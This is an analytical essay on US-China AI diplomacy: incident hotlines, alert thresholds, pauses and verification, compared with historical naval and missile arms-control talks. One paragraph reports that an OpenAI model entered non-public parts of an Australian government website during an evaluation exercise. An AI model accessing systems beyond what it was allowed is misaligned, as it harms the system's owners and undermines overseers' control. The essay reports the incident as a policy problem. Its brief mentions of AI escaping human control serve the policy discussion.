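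China and the United States went further in September. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) says the Chinese statement gave few details.

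The American and Chinese announcements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026," while the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026." The American text calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the November meeting the "next round," which fits the commerce ministry's claim that the first had already taken place.

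In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He said its purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

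It is unclear whether a separate November session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). The report doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or any rules for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

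### What would count as an incident?

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what either side would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised the question of thresholds on the day of the announcement, and EconoTimes reported that it was still unresolved in mid-November. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

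A case from June 2026 shows how hard it would be to draw the line. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have seen only an unexplained intrusion from the United States, and the American government might not have known about it until OpenAI did.

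A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a possible model. Each promised to notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The rule covered events that neither side could yet explain, so a government could call before finishing its investigation. But each government judged for itself whether the risk was serious enough to report, and the official American accounts of the false alarm of June 3, 1980, mention no contact with Moscow.

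A low threshold causes a different problem, because recipients might stop paying attention to frequent messages. If American officers had told Moscow about every signal that led to one of their 147 warning conferences around 1980, they would have sent about two messages a week, nearly all about harmless events. A sensible channel would probably have two levels, with technical staff exchanging routine reports and urgent alerts going to officials who can reach a leader.

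Staffing matters as much as the threshold. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, while the memorandum on crisis communications concerns the armed forces. If an AI-guided Chinese military drone strayed toward an American ship, the incident would involve both subjects, and each government would have to know which line to answer. The two sides could settle this by naming offices that are open at all hours and testing the line often, as American and Soviet operators did. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking," but India and Pakistan's weekly calls suggest that such a habit is not enough, because their line was working when the fighting began and Pakistan still chose not to use it to negotiate.

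Distrust could also limit what the messages contain. A government that reports a failure tells its rival about a weakness, so both sides will be tempted to say as little as possible. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

### Human authority and red lines

AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. "Major" and "involved" could both mean many things. A rule that requires only human involvement would have allowed the pace of the American strikes on Iran, so it does not by itself give the other side more time.

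A narrower rule might do more. Sisson proposes keeping human authority over cyberattacks, where software can act faster than officials can follow. If a person has to approve an attack, a program cannot start one by misreading an intrusion, and someone can first ask who was behind the intrusion. The rule would hinder defenders little if it let purely defensive software act without approval.

The time saved would again depend on the rule's wording. Requiring an officer to approve each attack on a named system would force a pause every time, but letting the officer approve a whole campaign in advance would leave the timing to software. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because a cyberattack looks much the same whether a person or a program launched it. The rule would therefore work best where a government already wants to control its own software. A promise to the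 rival would also give cautious officials an argument against impatient ones.

Jiang's proposal combines a hotline with red lines, which are acts that each side agrees not to commit. The two complement each other because operators can use the red lines to recognize urgent events, and a government that crosses one by accident can use the hotline to say so before the other side responds. Red lines are more useful when they concern effects a rival can see. For example, a ban on disrupting nuclear command networks would be easier to monitor than a ban on using AI to plan such an attack, although the victim would still need time to find out who was responsible.

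Red lines can also reduce a leader's freedom, as Kennedy's public pledge about Cuba did in 1962. If an agreement attached an automatic punishment to each red line, an accident could commit both governments to a confrontation. A duty to consult would be safer.

### Late, mistaken and false messages

Some messages will arrive too late to stop the event they describe. Two programs could finish attacking each other's networks within seconds, before anyone had reached the hotline. But leaders may not decide whether to retaliate until hours or days later, and a message can still affect that decision. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a port, and the victim's leaders plan to decide on a response after 24 hours. If the other government needs ten hours to discover that its own software was responsible and six more to agree to admit it, the victim has eight hours to consider the explanation. If the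 leaders had planned to decide after 12 hours, the explanation would arrive four hours too late.

The ten hours may be optimistic. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew for several minutes and came down in Pakistan, killing nobody. India did not publicly acknowledge the accident for two days, and Pakistan complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. Their agreement to announce ballistic missile tests did not cover cruise missiles or accidents. Leaders may also not know what their own agencies are doing. Biden said in 2023 that Xi had not known the Chinese balloon was over the United States.

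AI makes incidents harder to explain because investigators may have to work out both why a program acted as it did and who was in charge of it. Governments could therefore agree to send two messages. The first would report that something may have gone wrong and that the sender has ordered its systems to stop. The second would give the explanation once investigators had one. Detailed records of each system's actions would shorten the time between the two messages.

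The government receiving the message also has to believe it. A government that attacked on purpose might call it an accident to delay the response, just as diplomacy could serve as cover for mobilization in 1914. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack was accidental. The other government would report an accident after 90 percent of real accidents, but would also claim one after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The claim should then raise the victim's estimate to only 39 percent. If the other government would lie after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, the estimate should rise to 79 percent.

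An alert's value thus depends mostly on how hard it is to fake. A government can make its claim more believable by doing something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting down the system responsible, helping to repair the damage or showing investigators part of its records. These steps take longer than sending a message, and some would reveal secrets. A history of honest reports about small incidents would also help, which is another reason not to set the threshold too high.

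### Who gains from a pause?

Two governments could also agree in advance to pause after a serious incident. They would have to carry out the pause themselves, whereas a stock exchange halts trading for its traders. For example, they might promise not to retaliate outside their own networks for six hours after an alert.

A pause that applies equally to both sides can still favor one of them. In the tank example, the defender's reinforcements need four days to reach the border. Suppose both armies agree to halt for a week when the tanks are two days from the border and the reinforcements have not left their base. If talks fail, the tanks will arrive two days before the reinforcements. The pause would leave the defender no safer, so its generals would have good reason to oppose it.

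The defender would be better off if the tanks had to withdraw until they were more than four days away, or if its own reinforcements could keep moving to prepared positions behind the border. The attacker might object that the second arrangement lets only the defender improve its position. Negotiators would have to design the pause around what each force could do when the pause ended. Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped, which satellites can provide for tanks but not for software.

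The same applies to cyberattacks. If an alert froze all of the victim's activity, an attacker could send a false one and keep attacking. An agreement could avoid this by letting the victim defend and repair its own systems during the pause, and by ending the pause at once if the attack continues. The six hours would then delay only retaliation. A country whose forces can survive until the next day loses little by waiting, but one that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders within the hour will probably refuse to wait, even if it has signed the agreement.

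## Did earlier arms races leave time to negotiate limits, and does AI?

Hotlines and pauses help governments that already have their weapons. Over years, governments can also limit the weapons themselves, as long as they reach a deal before they finish building them. In four major twentieth-century negotiations, governments usually had enough time but not always the will to agree, and their limits tended to leave out the newest weapons. AI developers now make large advances in less time than most of those talks took.

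### Battleships, 1908 to 1922

Germany began to expand its navy in 1898. In 1906 Britain finished HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, and both countries started building ships like it. Each ship took two to three years to build. Parliaments voted on the money, and foreign naval attachés could usually find out what was under construction, so each side had a fair idea of the fleet it would face two years later.

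That confidence failed in 1909, when British officials suspected that Germany was secretly ordering guns and armor early to finish its ships ahead of schedule. Germany had placed some contracts early but did not speed up the ships. Before this became clear, Britain had ordered eight large warships in a year instead of four.

Britain and Germany discussed naval limits on and off from 1908 to 1913. In February 1912 Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin, and Germany asked for a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a war on the continent. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and Germany went ahead with a larger fleet. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, then proposed a "naval holiday," a year in which neither side would start a new battleship, but Germany was not interested. Five years was plenty of time to negotiate over ships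 that took two or three years to build. The talks failed because Germany's demand concerned alliances, and Britain would not make concessions on those in return for limits on ships. By 1913 Germany was spending more on its army and had largely accepted second place at sea, so the naval race had slowed without a treaty before war began in 1914.

The Washington Naval Conference was much quicker. It opened on November 12, 1921, when the United States, Britain and Japan all had building programs they could hardly afford after the First World War. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by naming the ships each country should scrap. Five countries signed a treaty 86 days later. It set American, British and Japanese tonnage in battleships and battlecruisers at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and halted most new construction for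 ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, because a battleship was hard to hide. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would accept 60 percent of the American tonnage, although it was demanding 70.

Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, but Japan refused, insisting that the ship was already finished. To restore the balance, the other countries let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. The treaty also capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and navies soon began building cruisers up to the size limit. The countries did not agree on cruiser numbers until 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the original limits ended two years later.

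### Missiles, 1967 to 1991

President Johnson proposed limits on nuclear missiles and missile defenses in 1967. The American and Soviet governments planned to announce on August 21, 1968, that they would hold a summit, but Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia the night before, and Johnson canceled it. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972.

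The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two sites each, later one. Missile defenses needed large radars that took years to build, and satellites could photograph the construction. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty. The two governments argued about it for six years before the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never entered service. Because the radar took so long to build, the United States had years to respond without needing a new weapon.

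The other agreement, the SALT I interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers. Satellite images could be used to count silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. On August 16, 1968, days before the canceled summit announcement, the United States first tested missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. It began deploying them in June 1970, while the negotiators were still meeting. It eventually put three-warhead missiles in 550 silos, allowing up to 1,650 warheads without breaking the freeze. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

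If talks had begun in the fall of 1968, they would have started more than a year before that deployment, when a ban on flight tests could still have stopped the new missiles. But in 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to reject. The American proposal required on-site inspections, and the Soviet proposal allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The delay removed an opportunity to stop the missiles, but neither government seems to have wanted that opportunity badly.

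Negotiations on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) opened in June 1982 and lasted nine years, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Inspectors could look under the nose cones of missiles to count the warheads, which solved a problem left over from SALT. But both countries deployed new missiles during the talks, including Soviet missiles that moved by road and rail. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing and its nuclear-armed successor states had to join.

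| Negotiation | Time to produce the weapon | Length of talks | What the limits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 2 to 3 years for a battleship | About 5 years, on and off | No agreement |
| Washington Conference | About 3 years for a battleship | 12 weeks | The number of cruisers |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | 22 months from the first test of multiple warheads to deployment | 30 months | Warheads per missile |
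| START I | Roughly 10 years for a new missile | 9 years | Most cruise missiles on ships |

New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, took only about a year to negotiate because START I had already supplied the definitions and inspection methods. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did, but President Trump said he preferred a new treaty. Satellites can still count silos, but American inspectors no longer check how many warheads Russian missiles carry. Either country could add stored warheads to its missiles over months or years, and the other would have less warning.

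### Short development cycles

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. START I took more than twice as long to negotiate.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei added that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the pace of progress doubled, AI would change as much during talks as long as SALT I, which took about two and a half years, as it previously did in five years.

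Limits on a fast-moving technology are hard to negotiate because negotiators have to define what they are limiting. SALT's negotiators could at least agree on what a silo was, but a limit on a particular kind of AI model might be out of date before anyone signed it. Thomas Schelling had already seen this danger in arms agreements in 1960.

### Progress that is hard to see from outside

The defense analyst Robbin Laird points out in *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (2026) that a major AI advance could happen entirely inside a secure computing facility, with nothing like a missile test for satellites to photograph. Other countries might first learn of the advance when it is used.

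Nuclear inspectors also faced objects that looked alike, such as two Soviet missiles that Fujimoto and Benz describe as identical from the outside, although only one was legal. Experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model is capable of. Researchers are developing methods to interpret models' inner workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

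Another approach is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Placing Chinese evaluators in an American company, or American ones in a Chinese company, would be much harder because each government would worry about spying.

### Civilian uses and easy copying

Governments could scrap battleships because nobody needed them for anything except war. AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and study how to make models safe. An inspector who counted the chips in a data center would not know which of these uses they served. Banning all of them would be very expensive, and private companies would resist because they compete for customers, unlike the builders of the first nuclear weapons.

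Software is also much easier to copy than a warship. A country that agreed to delete a model could keep a hidden copy, and spies could steal a model that a country had not shared. Copying can help diplomacy by making a lead worth less, if rivals soon catch up with each other's advances. But it also means that an agreement among today's leading countries may not last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better methods will eventually let others build very powerful AI with ordinary hardware.

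### Would a sudden lead tempt rivals to strike?

Some analysts worry that AI systems will soon improve their successors with little human help, so that a small lead could quickly become decisive and leave rivals no time to bargain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage a country's bid for such a lead before it succeeded, and that fear of sabotage could deter the country from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A rival might first corrupt a training run with a cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb the data center.

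The political scientist James Fearon has modeled when a secret buildup makes an attack worthwhile. In Fearon (2011), *Arming and Arms Races*, two countries choose in each period whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. The countries build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If both have *a* units, that means

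*a* + 1 < *ma*.

When *m* is 3, one unit each is enough, because a rival that secretly built another would have only a two-to-one advantage. When *m* is 1.5, each country needs three. Poor monitoring raises the number. If a country could add three units before anyone noticed, each would need seven, with *m* still at 1.5.

The model is reassuring because a secret unit matters less as arsenals grow, but that might not be true of AI. If a hidden program could always double a country's capability, it would give that country a two-to-one advantage however capable both sides already were. That would exceed an *m* of 1.5, so no amount of building would make the countries safe. But *m* is probably very high between nuclear-armed countries, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities. An AI lead would have to overcome that deterrent to be decisive, and Rendall and colleagues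 cite Fearon's more recent argument that countermeasures could preserve it even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Its 1946 proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed, but the Soviet Union built its own bomb rather than give in or attack. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and decided against it. These cases are only a partial guide to AI, because the country that was behind had years to catch up and governments could understand the weapon. Restraint would be harder if a lead in AI became decisive within months.

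Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that AI would lead to a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might not stop a program, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept the risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a cause of tension between the United States and China.

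Sabotage might delay a rival's program without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Deleting an AI model would achieve even less if its owner had a backup. Destroying the chips could set a program back for longer, but it would look much more like an act of war. Covert sabotage also leaves the victim unsure who did it and how far the damage extends, which could make the next crisis more dangerous.

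A government that threatens sabotage has to know how far its rival's program has progressed, or it may attack too early or too late. With that knowledge, it can probably also check whether the rival is keeping to an agreed limit. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring, though the threat of it could persuade a government to accept inspectors.

### Signs that there is more time

Before a better AI model can add to military power, armed forces have to buy the software, connect it to their weapons and train people to use it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and nine years passed before the air campaign in Iran showed what its targeting software could do in a large war. A rival might therefore have years between an AI breakthrough and the resulting military threat, although AI that wrote its own software or attacked computer networks could shorten that interval.

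Chips and data centers are also visible. A large data center needs a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, so satellites and power records can help locate it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting there. They would learn how much computing power a country had, much as SALT's negotiators learned from satellites how many launchers each side had.

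The United States and China may not be in an arms race at all. According to Rendall and colleagues, China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also point out that an arms race normally has a winner, whereas every country could lose if any of them built an AI that escaped human control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Governments have a similar reason to share methods for keeping AI under control.

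If this is right, time is short mainly because companies are competing, and domestic laws could ease much of that pressure without a treaty. But public evidence about China's intentions cannot rule out a secret program. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could start one.

### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) explains how an agreement to stop developing stronger AI might weaken over time. Gan imagines a leader that is six months ahead of a follower when both stop. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has to discover this and restart its own program before the follower catches up. The leader's buffer time is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

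At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. This is longer than its six-month lag because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after a year the follower would need only 8.6 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

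Gan then asks when inspections are worthwhile. In his example, each country gets 2.5 units of benefit from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 if both end up racing. A 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, although 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. As the time to respond shrinks, countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the same 32 percent chance. Each is willing to give up as much as 1.5 units for monitoring, the difference between cooperating and racing.

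| Months into the pause | Time a cheater needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, the cost passes 1.5 and the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan was testing Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the United States and China to pause for five years, which is much longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

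Gan made up the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking the leader for a few months would be a serious strategic gain. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating in this scenario, because the leader would still finish first after restarting. The more useful result is that an inspection system has to get faster during a pause. The time available to inspectors shrinks in the model because computing power keeps growing, so a pause that also stopped the installation of new chips would slow or stop that shrinkage. The Washington treaty did something similar by scrapping half-built ships along with finished ones.

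### A waiting period for new models

In the September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers used it to make models safer. In *Part 2*, published in November, he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a set of laws instead. One would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate.

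The delays add up over several generations of models, but companies can keep doing research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rest on forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If they are roughly right, the resulting delay would be longer than the Washington Conference, but only about a seventh as long as the SALT I talks and well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

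Amodei wants outside evaluators to verify such commitments with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do in some banks. They could check which model a company's researchers were using, since using a model leaves records. At present the companies mostly supervise themselves. In September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

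An American law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China in other ways, such as by restricting chip exports. In Gan's example, a leader that stopped completely would have a year before the follower caught up, so it might be able to delay for a few months and stay ahead. But that delay would use up part of the lead that the United States would need later. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the lead, and so wants a deal with China. Export controls could make China less willing to accept one, though China might also have more reason to negotiate if it expected to fall behind.

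### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes and have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

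A numerical limit on a model's perplexity would be easier to negotiate than a vague promise of caution, but earlier treaties suggest that companies would find ways around it. Navies built more cruisers when a treaty limited battleships, and the United States added warheads when SALT froze launchers. Developers could likewise leave a model's perplexity unchanged and improve its skills through later training or better tools. Someone outside the company would also have to measure perplexity on text the model had not seen and check that the company was not hiding a stronger model.

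Competing American companies might accept such a limit if it bound all of them, though Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. Chinese developers would have less reason to join an American scheme, and outsiders could not easily test an AI model they kept secret. A joint cap on large data centers would be cruder but easier to check, and would slow the clock in Gan's model.

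### Arms control for military AI

Anthropic has suggested a wider agreement to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reports that the company gave few details but said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show they had slowed down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the idea an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down. The missile treaty is an imperfect model for AI because inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed and then monitor the factory. But this is a stronger objection to a sudden global pause than to a smaller first step.

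Fujimoto and Benz want governments to limit military uses of AI that could cause a catastrophe, but they acknowledge that it may be too early for such limits. In the meantime, they favor confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals about research on military AI, and they want AI researchers to develop the missing verification tools. Rivals could join these measures without giving up a weapon, and governments could begin before the tools exist. Cooperation on detecting nuclear tests also came before a treaty limiting them. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear explosions. Five years later, their governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions, but not underground, where tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes.
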